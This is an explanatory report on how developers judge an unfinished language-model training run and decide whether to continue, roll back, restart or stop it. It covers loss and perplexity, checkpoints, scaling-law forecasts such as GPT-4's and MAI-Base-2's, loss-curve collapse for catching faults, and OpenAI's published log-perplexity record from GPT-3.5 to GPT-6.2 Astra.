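# Judging whether an AI training run is heading toward general capability, and when to stop it

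## What developers can see while a model is still training

A training run trains one AI model continuously under a fixed plan for data, model size and computing budget. For the largest models, a run takes weeks or months and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The model may show little notable ability for much of that time, but its developers have to keep deciding whether to continue. Suppose a team is halfway through a run and has spent half the money, and the model writes passable sentences but fails most of the important tests. A healthy run and one that will never produce a very capable model can both look like this. The team has only a few measurements to judge by, and most of them are indirect.

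### How developers train a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, developers feed the model a huge body of text and other data, and it repeatedly predicts the next token. In each training step, the software processes one batch of data and adjusts every weight slightly in a way that would have improved the predictions on that batch. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes six open models. The team trained the largest, which has about 375 billion parameters, for 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each, or about 15 trillion tokens in all.

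During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this is the basis of the model's intelligence, and that nearly everything else developers do to the model only harnesses what pretraining produces. The best-known of the other methods is reinforcement learning (RL), training by trial and reward, which now usually follows pretraining. In the K2-Horizon version, the model acts in an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scores the outcome, and training shifts the weights toward the behaviour that succeeded. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge and the later stages let the model access it.

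The training software periodically saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint. A checkpoint holds the weights, the run's place in the data, and whatever else training needs to resume from that exact point. Checkpoints are large. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) gives a size of 232 gigabytes for a 20-billion-parameter model at Argonne National Laboratory, and training pauses for about 24 seconds if it has to wait for the save. Teams therefore balance the time and storage that checkpoints take against the work they would lose in a crash. The K2 Team saved about every 250 steps and kept roughly one checkpoint in twenty for later testing.

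The learning rate, which is the size of each correction to the weights, also matters a good deal for judging an unfinished run. Developers usually raise it at the start, hold it high for most of the run and lower it toward the end. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a typical schedule. Over 25 trillion tokens, the learning rate rose for the first 200 billion, stayed at its peak until 20 trillion, and then fell over the last 5 trillion to a hundredth of that peak.

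### Loss and perplexity

The main number in pretraining is the loss, the average error of the model's predictions. For each of N tokens, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Take the natural log of each probability, average the logs and change the sign:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct token)

A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1 and have a loss of 0. Raschka illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.20 to "really" after "I", 0.50 to "like" after "I really", and 0.65 to "chocolate" after "I really like" (these probabilities are made up). The negative logs are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.43, and the loss is their average, 0.91.

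On text, loss has a second name, log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to it:

perplexity = e^L

In the example, e^0.91 is about 2.5, so the model is roughly as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely ones. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 250,624 tokens in the vocabulary of the larger K2-Horizon models would have a loss of about 12.4. Real runs cover most of the range between these values. In *Manacá-1B* (2026), the report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, the training loss falls from 11.41 to 2.48. Differences that look tiny on a loss chart are larger than they seem, because the loss is logarithmic and a fall of 0.1 always cuts the perplexity by nearly 10%.

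Training software computes the training loss at every step, but each step uses a different batch of text, and some batches are harder to predict than others. For a steadier measure, developers keep some text out of training and measure the loss on that same held-out text each time. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), the record of a fully documented small run, the training loss sometimes rose because the mix of data varied, while the held-out loss fell at every checkpoint. A team that saw only the training loss might have looked for a fault that did not exist. A change of data can also make a model seem to improve more than it has. Foreman shows the loss of one Argonne model dropping each time the team switched to a new data mix, and some of a drop like that may just mean that the new text is easier to predict.

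Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can lower the loss per token by cutting more finely, since smaller pieces are easier to guess. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) lists this among the obvious problems with perplexity as a measure, along with differences in data, and adds that perplexity covers only pretraining and so misses at least half the picture. The safe comparison is between models from one developer on one fixed text, as in OpenAI's published series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes that series as the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed held-out dataset from the company's codebase.

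### What arrives during a run

The loss curve gains a point with every training step. It mostly drifts down, with occasional sharp jumps called spikes. Many spikes pass within a few steps, and large runs have plenty of them.

Alongside the loss, developers watch the gradient norm. The gradient is the list of changes to the weights computed from a batch, before the learning rate scales them, and the norm is its overall size. A sudden large value means that the changes computed from one batch are unusually large. When Foreman's colleagues tried to start training an 80-billion-parameter model, the norm became infinite one step before the loss failed, while the loss still looked flat. In the K2-Horizon runs, the norm was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike. Ten steps is long enough for software to respond but far too short to help developers judge how a run will turn out. The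 OPEN-1B software, for example, shrank any gradient with a norm above 1 and skipped five updates whenever the norm passed 5, which happened twice in the run.

Much of the log records hardware trouble. Large runs spread the work over thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the calculation, and a failure in any one of them can halt the whole run. Foreman cites Meta's Llama 3 405B run, which had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, about one every three hours, and recovered automatically from 99% of them. A crash like this loses the steps since the last checkpoint but has no bearing on the model's quality. Silent faults are more worrying, because no error message appears and the loss still looks fine. Teams therefore also track throughput, the number of tokens the system processes per second, which also determines when the run will end and how much it will cost.

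Developers also test selected checkpoints on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores come closest to measuring what the team wants to know, and they reveal problems that the loss doesn't; Foreman calls falling loss "necessary, not sufficient". But the scores are noisy, and a weak model may score no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test. A score from the middle of a run also means little on its own. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a practical guide to training, recommends starting the tests early and comparing each checkpoint with one from an earlier model at the same stage. A team building its first model, or its first of a new kind, may have no earlier model to compare it with.

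### Why a reading taken midway is too low

When developers lower the learning rate near the end of training, the loss drops by more than the trend so far would suggest. The usual explanation is that a high learning rate makes each correction large, so the weights keep overshooting good values, and lowering the rate lets them settle. The drop itself is undisputed, but this explanation may be too simple. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* calls the mechanism behind the drop "poorly understood".

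A team can find out how much quality is hidden at a given moment by splitting off a copy of the model and lowering the learning rate on the copy alone. This is expensive. NVIDIA's team estimated that a few such side runs could use about 4 trillion tokens' worth of computing, or 16% of the pretraining budget. They took a cheaper route and averaged the weights of recent checkpoints, which imitates the effect of a lower rate. During the long plateau the averaged models scored 2 to 4 points higher than the single checkpoints, on the mean of twelve benchmarks. Once the real learning rate came down the gap narrowed, and by the end it had largely gone. (NVIDIA's figure flatters the averaging slightly, because at each point the team tried three ways of doing it and reported the best.)

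A difference of two to four points would matter to a team comparing two close designs, but it would not turn a hopeless model into a useful one. Later training stages probably make a bigger difference. After pretraining, the K2-Horizon models went through mid-training, a further round of next-token prediction on more selective data that included long documents, reasoning and records of software agents at work. For the largest model, this round used about 1.9 trillion tokens. Before mid-training, the models had trained only on stretches of about 8,000 tokens, so testing them on a whole book would have been pointless. RL and training on worked demonstrations came after mid-training. A model fresh from pretraining continues text, but it has had little practice at answering requests or completing tasks, which is what most people would test it on.

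Bad models also improve when the learning rate falls and the later stages of training begin, so the prospect of these gains is no reason for optimism about any particular run. The team can allow for the effect by comparing an unfinished model with a comparable unfinished model.

### The four choices

A team can continue, roll back, restart or stop.

Developers continue a run by default, and they can wait for a spike to pass, replace a broken machine or change the data without losing progress. When an earlier Hugging Face model, SmolLM2, fell short of its targets in mathematics and coding, its developers built new datasets and added them partway through training.

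In a rollback, developers return the run to an earlier checkpoint and continue with something changed. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting the batch size during training, recounts how Google's team saw roughly 20 spikes while training the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and dealt with them by going back about 100 steps and skipping the data that had set off the spike. Not every spike calls for a rollback. In *K2-V2* (2025), the report on K2-Horizon's predecessor, the developers continued through a narrow spike but rolled back after a cluster of wide ones.

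A program decided when to roll back K2-Horizon's largest model. Every half hour it checked the last 35 minutes of losses, and if it found ten consecutive steps above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2, it returned the run to the last checkpoint before the trouble began. The run had 40 rollbacks in total, including some triggered in other ways. Rollbacks are routine, and even the deepest one here discarded only 4,217 steps, less than 1% of pretraining.

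In a restart, the team discards the weights and begins again from random ones, keeping only what it learned from the run. (Engineers also say "restart" when they relaunch a crashed job from its latest checkpoint, which is a much smaller step.) Hugging Face bases the decision on how severe the problem is and where it comes from. If a fault has been there since the first step, every checkpoint contains its effects, so the team must either accept the damage or start over.

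Stopping a run means ending it permanently and using the machines for other work. The company keeps the checkpoints and may still release one as a lesser product than it had planned. Companies can also halt a run for safety, out of concern about what the model might do rather than doubt that it will ever be capable enough.

### What the decision depends on

The team should find out early whether something is broken. A bug, a bad stretch of data or a faulty chip can make a sound plan look hopeless, and a rollback or restart may fix the problem. If a thorough search turns up nothing, the plan itself is probably causing the poor results, and running it again would lead to the same results. But a search can only rule out the faults that someone thought to look for.

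Developers can also estimate the final loss from smaller or earlier runs, often with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute (the amount of calculation). This gives them a forecast to compare the loss against midway through a run. If the loss is close to the forecast, the run is on course, however little the model can do yet. If it is well above the forecast, the team has reason to suspect a problem, even when the curve is smooth and still falling.

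Developers usually want general capability, meaning competence across many different tasks, including tasks the model was not trained for. A good final loss doesn't show which abilities a model has gained, because the loss is an average over many predictions. It can fall because the model has become better at arithmetic or at predicting the boilerplate on web pages. To judge whether the loss it expects will bring the abilities it wants, the team also needs evidence from other models that reached a similar loss on the same text.

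Finally, developers have to weigh the remaining cost of the run against what the finished model would be worth and what else the same machines could do in the meantime. The money already spent shouldn't affect the decision, because it is gone either way. A run with no problems and a respectable forecast may still not be worth finishing if, by the time it ends, its developers could train a better model for less.

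## Predicting where a run will end: GPT-4 and later model families

To judge an unfinished run against a forecast, developers need the forecast early, preferably before the run begins. They make the forecast by training a series of much smaller models, often called a scaling ladder, with the same design and kind of data as the large one. They record the final loss of each small run, fit a curve to these losses and extend it to the compute of the large run.

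### Fitting a scaling law

The usual curve is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

Here C is the compute in FLOP, and L(C) is the final loss of a well-tuned run using that much compute. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute would remove, since nothing can predict text perfectly. The rest, aC^(−b), is the reducible loss, which falls by a factor of 10^b with every tenfold increase in compute.

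To fit the curve by hand, guess a value for c, subtract it from each measured loss and take logs:

ln(L − c) = ln a − b ln C

If the guess for c is right, the points lie on a straight line with slope −b; otherwise they curve, and c needs a different value. In practice, software searches for all three constants at once.

Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 supplies a real set of constants to work with. It is a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 80 billion for any one token (a design called mixture of experts). Its pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 GPUs, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, quote the formula that Microsoft AI (2026) fitted to the final losses:

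L(C) = 0.428 × (C/10^22)^(−0.177) + 0.696

Suppose only the ladder has been trained so far. Its largest model has about 7 billion active parameters and trains on 625 tokens per active parameter, or 4.4 trillion tokens in total. A common rule estimates compute as 6 × active parameters × tokens, which gives about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. At that compute, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.256 and a total loss of 0.952. The planned model, with 80 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens, needs about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 130 times as much. Since 130^(−0.177) is 0.42, the reducible loss should shrink to 0.108. Adding the irreducible loss of 0.696 gives a forecast of 0.804.

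A forecast like this is sensitive to the floor. By the same formula, the smallest model in the ladder, with about 0.7 billion active parameters, should end at 1.274. A different curve, with a floor of 0.650 and an exponent of 0.158, passes through both 1.274 and 0.952 but reaches 0.790 at the larger scale. The gap between 0.804 and 0.790 is small, but closing it on Microsoft's curve would take more than twice the compute. Developers therefore need several models between the smallest and the largest, and it helps to leave one or two out of the fit as a check. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that the effect of an error in the exponent grows in proportion to the log of the distance forecast.

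Published scaling-law fits have a mixed record. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) traces discrepancies between two of the best-known scaling laws, from 2020 and 2022, to small-scale experiments. It also cites a 2025 survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), Choshen, Zhang and Andreas wrote that there was still little work on how best to fit these curves. They gathered the losses and test scores of 485 published models to study the question.

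### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses almost nothing about how the company built the model, but it does describe how the company predicted the model's final loss. Extensive tuning was impractical on a run as large as GPT-4's, so OpenAI worked on training methods that behave the same way at every size. It used these methods to train smaller models, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their final losses. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any partial results from that run. OpenAI measured the losses on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

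GPT-4's final loss fell on the predicted curve. OpenAI calls the prediction highly accurate and plots the result, but gives no percentage error. It also withheld the models' sizes and absolute compute (the chart sets GPT-4's compute to 1), so outsiders can't convert any error into an amount of wasted compute.

OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to ability. HumanEval is a set of problems that ask for short Python functions, and the pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average log of the pass rate follows a power law too:

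−(average of ln pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The log scale shows progress that an ordinary score misses. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a test that allows one try will almost always record a failure, and it will usually still record one after the model improves to once in 100. On the log scale, that improvement counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. But measuring it takes a great many attempts, and it can't be measured on problems that a small model never solves. OpenAI restricted the formula to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once.

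For the forecast, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI charts, was very accurate. Predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The accuracy is impressive given the gap in compute, but the forecast leaves out the problems that small models could not solve at all, which a team would most want to predict.

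The method failed on some tasks. OpenAI's example is Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of the outcome. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen with size among earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from those models would have wrongly predicted a further drop.

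Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. A model gets a question right only if it gives the correct answer more probability than each of the listed wrong ones. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the unpredictability to the probability on the wrong choices. A model can give the correct answer steadily more probability and still get the question wrong because one wrong choice also became more likely.

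Later forecasts have usually extrapolated less far than the thousandfold forecast for HumanEval. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2026) predicts benchmark accuracy directly, for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those used in the fit.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how high the best finished models score at a given amount of pretraining compute. Using thousands of open models, they estimated a ceiling for each of six benchmarks, defined as the score that only 2% of models at that compute exceed. They fitted the ceiling on models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models under the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%, but on hard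 mathematics the ceiling kept rising.

In one of their comparisons, models that had only been pretrained often scored below others that had used less compute, but the ceiling on scores after later training rose far more steadily with compute. Compute was therefore a better guide than a checkpoint's raw score to what the model could become. But the ceiling describes the best of many models, and a faulty run with the same compute may never get near it.

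### One curve for models of different sizes

A scaling law gives only the end of a run. A team at the halfway mark needs to know what a healthy run's loss would be at halfway, with the learning rate still high and the final drop still to come. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that small models can supply this as well. Loss curves from models of different sizes start and end at different values, but after a simple rescaling they fall on one shared curve. The name for this, collapse, comes from physics. The rescaling has three steps:

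1. Replace the step number with x, the fraction of the run completed, so that every curve runs from 0 to 1.
2. Subtract the irreducible loss, taken from the scaling law, from every point.
3. Divide each curve by its own final value, so that every curve ends at 1.

As a formula, for a run of length T with a floor of c:

ℓ(x) = (L(xT) − c) / (L(T) − c)

Suppose the floor is 2.0. A small model has a loss of 3.20 halfway through its run and 3.00 at the end, so its rescaled loss at halfway is 1.20/1.00 = 1.2. A larger model goes from 2.72 at halfway to 2.60 at the end, so its rescaled loss at halfway is 0.72/0.60, which is also 1.2. In both runs, the loss above the floor falls by a sixth between halfway and the end.

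For a constant learning rate, the algebra shows why this happens. Qiu and colleagues start from a common description of the loss after t tokens in a model with p parameters, in units that make the other constants disappear:

L = c + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

One term shrinks with more data and the other with more parameters. The cheapest way to reach a given loss keeps the two in a fixed proportion at the end of training, so that the data term is r times the parameter term, with r = ν/μ. At fraction x of the run the data term is then r·x^(−μ)·p^(−ν). Dividing by the final reducible loss cancels p^(−ν) everywhere:

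ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

This formula does not include the model's size. When the learning rate falls during the run, the formula no longer fits the curves, but they line up even more closely. Qiu and colleagues explain the alignment with a separate model of the noise in training. Over as much as the last half of training, the rescaled curves of different models differed less than the reducible losses did across repeated runs of one model from different random starting points. Dividing each curve by its own final value removes much of the random variation specific to that run.

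These were small experiments, on models of about 10 to 80 million parameters that predicted image data or chess moves, plus some simpler networks. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, took the idea to language models at the chip company Cerebras. Their Celerity family has five sizes from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They found that the curves line up when the following stay the same from one size to the next:

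- The number of training tokens per parameter. With more tokens per parameter, the loss falls earlier and then flattens for longer.
- The shape of the learning-rate schedule, measured in fractions of the run.
- The optimizer's timescale, τ = B/(ηλD), where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, D the total number of tokens, and λ the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Because of that shrinking, old corrections fade, and τ is roughly the fraction of the run over which they last.

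The team also has to adjust the starting weights and the learning rate to each model's size using known rules. Meta's Llama 2 models varied in both tokens per parameter and τ, and their curves do not line up. In the Cerebras experiments, dividing by the final loss without subtracting a floor gave the best match, so the second step of the rescaling was unnecessary. Bergsma and colleagues leave the reason for later work.

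Holding tokens per parameter fixed keeps the compute needed for the reference curve low, because a model a tenth of the size then needs a tenth of the data and about a hundredth of the compute.

### Finding a fault

Qiu and colleagues showed that the shared curve can reveal a mistake that is not apparent from the final losses. When they deliberately scaled the learning rate wrongly in a set of small networks, the final losses at the smallest sizes almost matched those of properly scaled networks, but the rescaled curves visibly stopped overlapping.

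Bergsma and colleagues found a fault in their first attempt to train the 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity model on 424 billion tokens. The smoothed training loss showed a sudden rise only after 90% of the run. When the team used the rescaled curve of the 500-million-parameter model as a reference, they saw that the loss had started to drift near 60%, when they restarted the job on a different allocation of machines. Knowing the timing, they did not search for repeated text in the late training data. They tested different batch sizes against the reference and traced the drift to a numerical error in the code that computes the loss. The error appeared only with certain microbatch sizes (a microbatch is the portion of a batch that the hardware processes at one time). After fixing the code, they rolled the run back to a point before the drift, and the loss then followed the reference closely.

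About 30% of the run, or roughly 127 billion tokens, took place between the start of the drift and the visible rise. A live comparison with the smaller model could have saved most of that training.

A run can depart from the curve even when the code is correct. In the longest Celerity runs, with 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' training loss left the curve near the end because it had improved more than expected, while the loss on held-out text stayed where the team expected. Runs with 20 tokens per parameter differed slightly at the start, and Bergsma and colleagues attribute this to differences in how long the learning rate took to rise.

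The method is hard to use during a run because the rescaling divides by the final loss, which isn't known yet. The team can estimate that loss from a scaling law. Bergsma and colleagues instead chose the divisor that made the stretch from 25% to 50% of the run match the smallest model's curve, and then watched for later departures from that curve. This matching misses a fault that has raised the loss by the same proportion since the beginning, because the curve keeps its shape and only the divisor gets larger. To catch such a fault, the team has to compare the divisor with the final loss that the scaling law predicts.

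### Forecasting the final loss from part of a run

The divisor is a forecast of the final loss. If the reference curve is at 1.10 after 40% of training and the large model's loss at that point is 2.42, the large model should finish at 2.42/1.10 = 2.20. Matching a whole stretch of the curve instead of a single point averages out some of the noise.

Bergsma and colleagues used this to shorten sweeps, in which developers train the same model with several settings to find the best. Instead of finishing every run, they stopped each one early, predicted its final loss and picked the lowest. Each setting needs a reference curve with matching tokens per parameter, schedule and τ. To avoid training a new small model for every combination, they fitted a formula for the shape. Leaving out two small constants, it is

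ℓ(x) ≈ x^(−0.05) + b·η(x)^q

rescaled to end at 1, where η(x) is the learning rate as a fraction of its peak. The number b depends on τ, and q on the tokens per parameter. The team fitted both on models of 111 million parameters and then tested the formula on larger ones, ignoring the noisy first fifth of each run.

| Model size | Curves | Mean error of the predicted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 111 million (used for the fit) | 112 | 1.37% |
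| 266 million | 40 | 0.75% |
| 610 million | 102 | 1.07% |
| 1.7 billion | 21 | 0.66% |
| 3.3 billion | 7 | 0.54% |

The errors are smaller for the larger models partly because the team tried fewer extreme settings on them, so the method is probably less accurate for those models than the table suggests.

In a sweep of weight decay, the predictions picked a setting almost as good as the true best after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter one. Choosing the run with the lowest loss so far worked early on for the larger model but failed for the smaller. In a sweep of batch size at 1.7 billion parameters, prediction beat choosing the current leader only from 40% of training onward. The loss curves of runs with different values of τ can cross, so the run that leads midway may not finish best. When the team held τ fixed across batch sizes,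 the order stayed the same throughout, and stopping at 25% of training was safe.

The method failed for one very large batch size, 8,064 sequences, on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Each sequence was 2,048 tokens long, so a batch held about 16.5 million tokens and the whole run took only about 2,080 steps. The loss was very noisy for most of the first 60% of the run, which pushed it off the shared curve in the part the forecast relied on. More smoothing helped somewhat. Loss spikes generally cause the same problem, so a team that has just seen one should wait for the loss to settle before trusting a new forecast.

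### Forecasts for much larger runs

Bu and colleagues, at Meta, combined the two kinds of forecast in 2026. The scaling law provides the final loss, the shared curve provides the path to it, and together they give an expected loss for every moment of a run:

L(x) = (1 − Φ(x))·L₀ + Φ(x)·(aC^(−b) + c)

Φ(x) is the shared curve, which ends at 1, so the formula becomes the ordinary scaling law at the end of the run. L₀ is the amount subtracted before dividing. Bu and colleagues fit it to the curves instead of taking it from the scaling law. They also leave out the first steps, before the loss settles into its regular pattern. Using models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% along its whole loss curve. That model needed only about three times the compute of the largest one in the fit.

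The extrapolation to MAI-Base-2 was much longer. Bu and colleagues fitted the shared curve to Microsoft's ladder and to the first 3 of the large model's 95 published checkpoints, all from the first 23% of training. Their predictions for the other 92 were off by 0.34% on average and 0.68% at worst, and their prediction of the final loss was within 0.3%. On Microsoft's curve, a 0.3% error at this scale corresponds to about 13% of the compute, so a fault that wasted a tenth of the run could go unnoticed, but one that wasted half would be clear. Bu and colleagues made these predictions after the run had finished, using Microsoft's published scaling law, so this is a weaker test than a forecast recorded beforehand.

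In spring 2026, Marin, a project that trains models in the open, publicly predicted a final loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, before starting the 10^23 FLOP training run. The model finished with a lower loss than predicted, as Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. Publishing a forecast before the run prevents anyone from quietly adjusting the fit afterward or mentioning only the forecasts that came out well.

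Marin also released a ladder called Delphi, with a write-up titled "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit". According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), the recipe applies to runs that get the lowest loss for their compute. Many companies instead train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to use, and their forecasts have to account for the higher loss this gives for the same compute.

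### When there is no earlier family

All of these forecasts depend on a family of models with one design, one kind of data and settings that change with model size by fixed rules. A team with a new architecture or a new source of data has no such family, and a curve fitted to older models may give it a wrong forecast. The team can usually train a new series of small models with modest compute. The largest small model in Microsoft's series used less than 1% of the final run's compute.

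*Predict before you train* (2026) reports loss forecasts for models trained on records of jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. The physicists fitted a scaling law to 136 combinations of model size and compute, none above 3 × 10^18 FLOP. For each combination, they tried several learning rates and random starting points and kept the best run. Five models that they trained afterward finished with losses within 0.66% of the forecast, and within 0.26% on average. So loss can be predictable even on data very different from text, provided that the team first does the small runs carefully. But a new field offers little past experience of which abilities come with a given loss.

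The shape of the shared curve seems to carry over to new designs better than its level does. Bergsma and colleagues compared Celerity with their earlier models, which differed in vocabulary, data, text length and parts of the architecture, and the curves still roughly matched. A team without its own ladder could borrow such a curve to look for sudden departures from it. The curve would be less reliable for predicting the final loss, because even a small mismatch in shape causes an error in the forecast.

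Bergsma and colleagues tested only one optimizer, and only runs that passed through the data once. Bu and colleagues have since found shared curves with a second optimizer, and also in the MAI-Base-2 family, where Microsoft had the small models repeat their data to match the large one. If the large run changes data partway through, the small runs need to make the same change at the same fraction of training. Otherwise, the large model's loss will leave the curve at that point even if nothing is wrong.

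## Does lower loss mean more general capability? OpenAI's record from 2022 to 2026

A forecast can tell a team that its run will probably finish at a loss of, say, 0.80. To decide whether that is worth paying for, the team also needs to know what models with a loss of 0.80 can do. The longest public record on this question comes from OpenAI. In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on its held-out internal code. (A base model is the model as pretraining leaves it, before RL and the other later stages.)

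### The record

The values below come from 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report that lists every point on OpenAI's chart. Natural logs are assumed for the perplexities, as is usual in the field. Two models share a row where the chart gives them a single point, presumably because they have the same base model.

| Release | Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability named on the chart |
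|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 | Fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 | Does better if it thinks before answering |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | 2.48 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | 2.44 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 2.43 | |
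| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | 2.39 | Useful programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 2.33 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 2.29 | Cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 2.19 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 | |

The loss fell by only 0.025 in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then by five times as much in the next eleven months.

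OpenAI chose the ability labels in hindsight, and they are loose. The chart doesn't name the Millennium Prize problem, but in September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the motion of fluids, for the case with a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents, all running on an internal model, worked together to find it, so the result took a lot of machinery on top of a base model with a low loss. Pachocki's account of an internal evaluation on unsolved mathematics problems is more informative. He reports that breakthrough results started to come one after another once OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

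### Why better prediction might bring general ability

Pachocki's argument starts from the idea that prediction and compression are equivalent. A program that gives the next token a probability p can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. Based on their losses on OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 would need about 1.42 bits per token to store that code, and GPT-6.2 Astra would need about 1.10.

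To compress text further, a model has to find more of its regularities. It learns spelling, grammar and stock phrases early. After that, it has to get better at predicting tokens that are hard to guess without understanding something. To predict the expected value in a software test, for example, a model has to work out what the function returns. A large body of text contains such tokens from almost every subject, so training for one simple objective pushes the model to improve at many different tasks.

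Pachocki also thinks loss will stay useful longer than any particular benchmark. Today's tests are almost useless for measuring GPT-2 or GPT-3, and by GPT-4, models were already close to the maximum scores on the tests of that era. Public tests also leak into training data. According to a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking experiments, OpenAI turned to held-out internal code for GPT-4.5 because rising benchmark scores increasingly reflected memorization.

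A reader's comment on *The Slogan Strikes Again*, an essay about the idea that compression is intelligence, objects that humans are still much more generally intelligent than language models, even though the models already far outperform the best humans at predicting the next piece of a text. If so, a mind can be general without predicting text well. But a language model could still become more general as its predictions improve, and developers rely on that link.

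A bigger difficulty is that loss is an average. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 it fell by 0.020. Suppose one token in 200 needs a hard step of reasoning, and a model's probability for the correct token in those places rises from 1% to 50%. The negative log drops by 3.9 on each of them, which lowers the average by 0.020. A model could get the same improvement by raising its probability on every easy token from 90% to just under 92%, without changing any of its best guesses. The same fall in loss can therefore come from learning to reason or from slightly higher confidence in predictions that were already correct.

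### The break in early 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 released models, leaving out the internal one. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The factor of seven depends a good deal on the baseline. The first line averages a fall of 0.073 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a fall of about 0.009 a year from then until GPT-5.2. The 2026 pace is about 17 times the slower rate but only about twice the faster one. The second line is based on only five models.

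Automated research is one possible cause. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes most of the speed-up to long-term investment in research and compute and only part to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. According to a separate OpenAI report from the same month, humans came up with every idea that the pretraining staff listed as important for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers developed their ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant, and a few credited it with a key insight.

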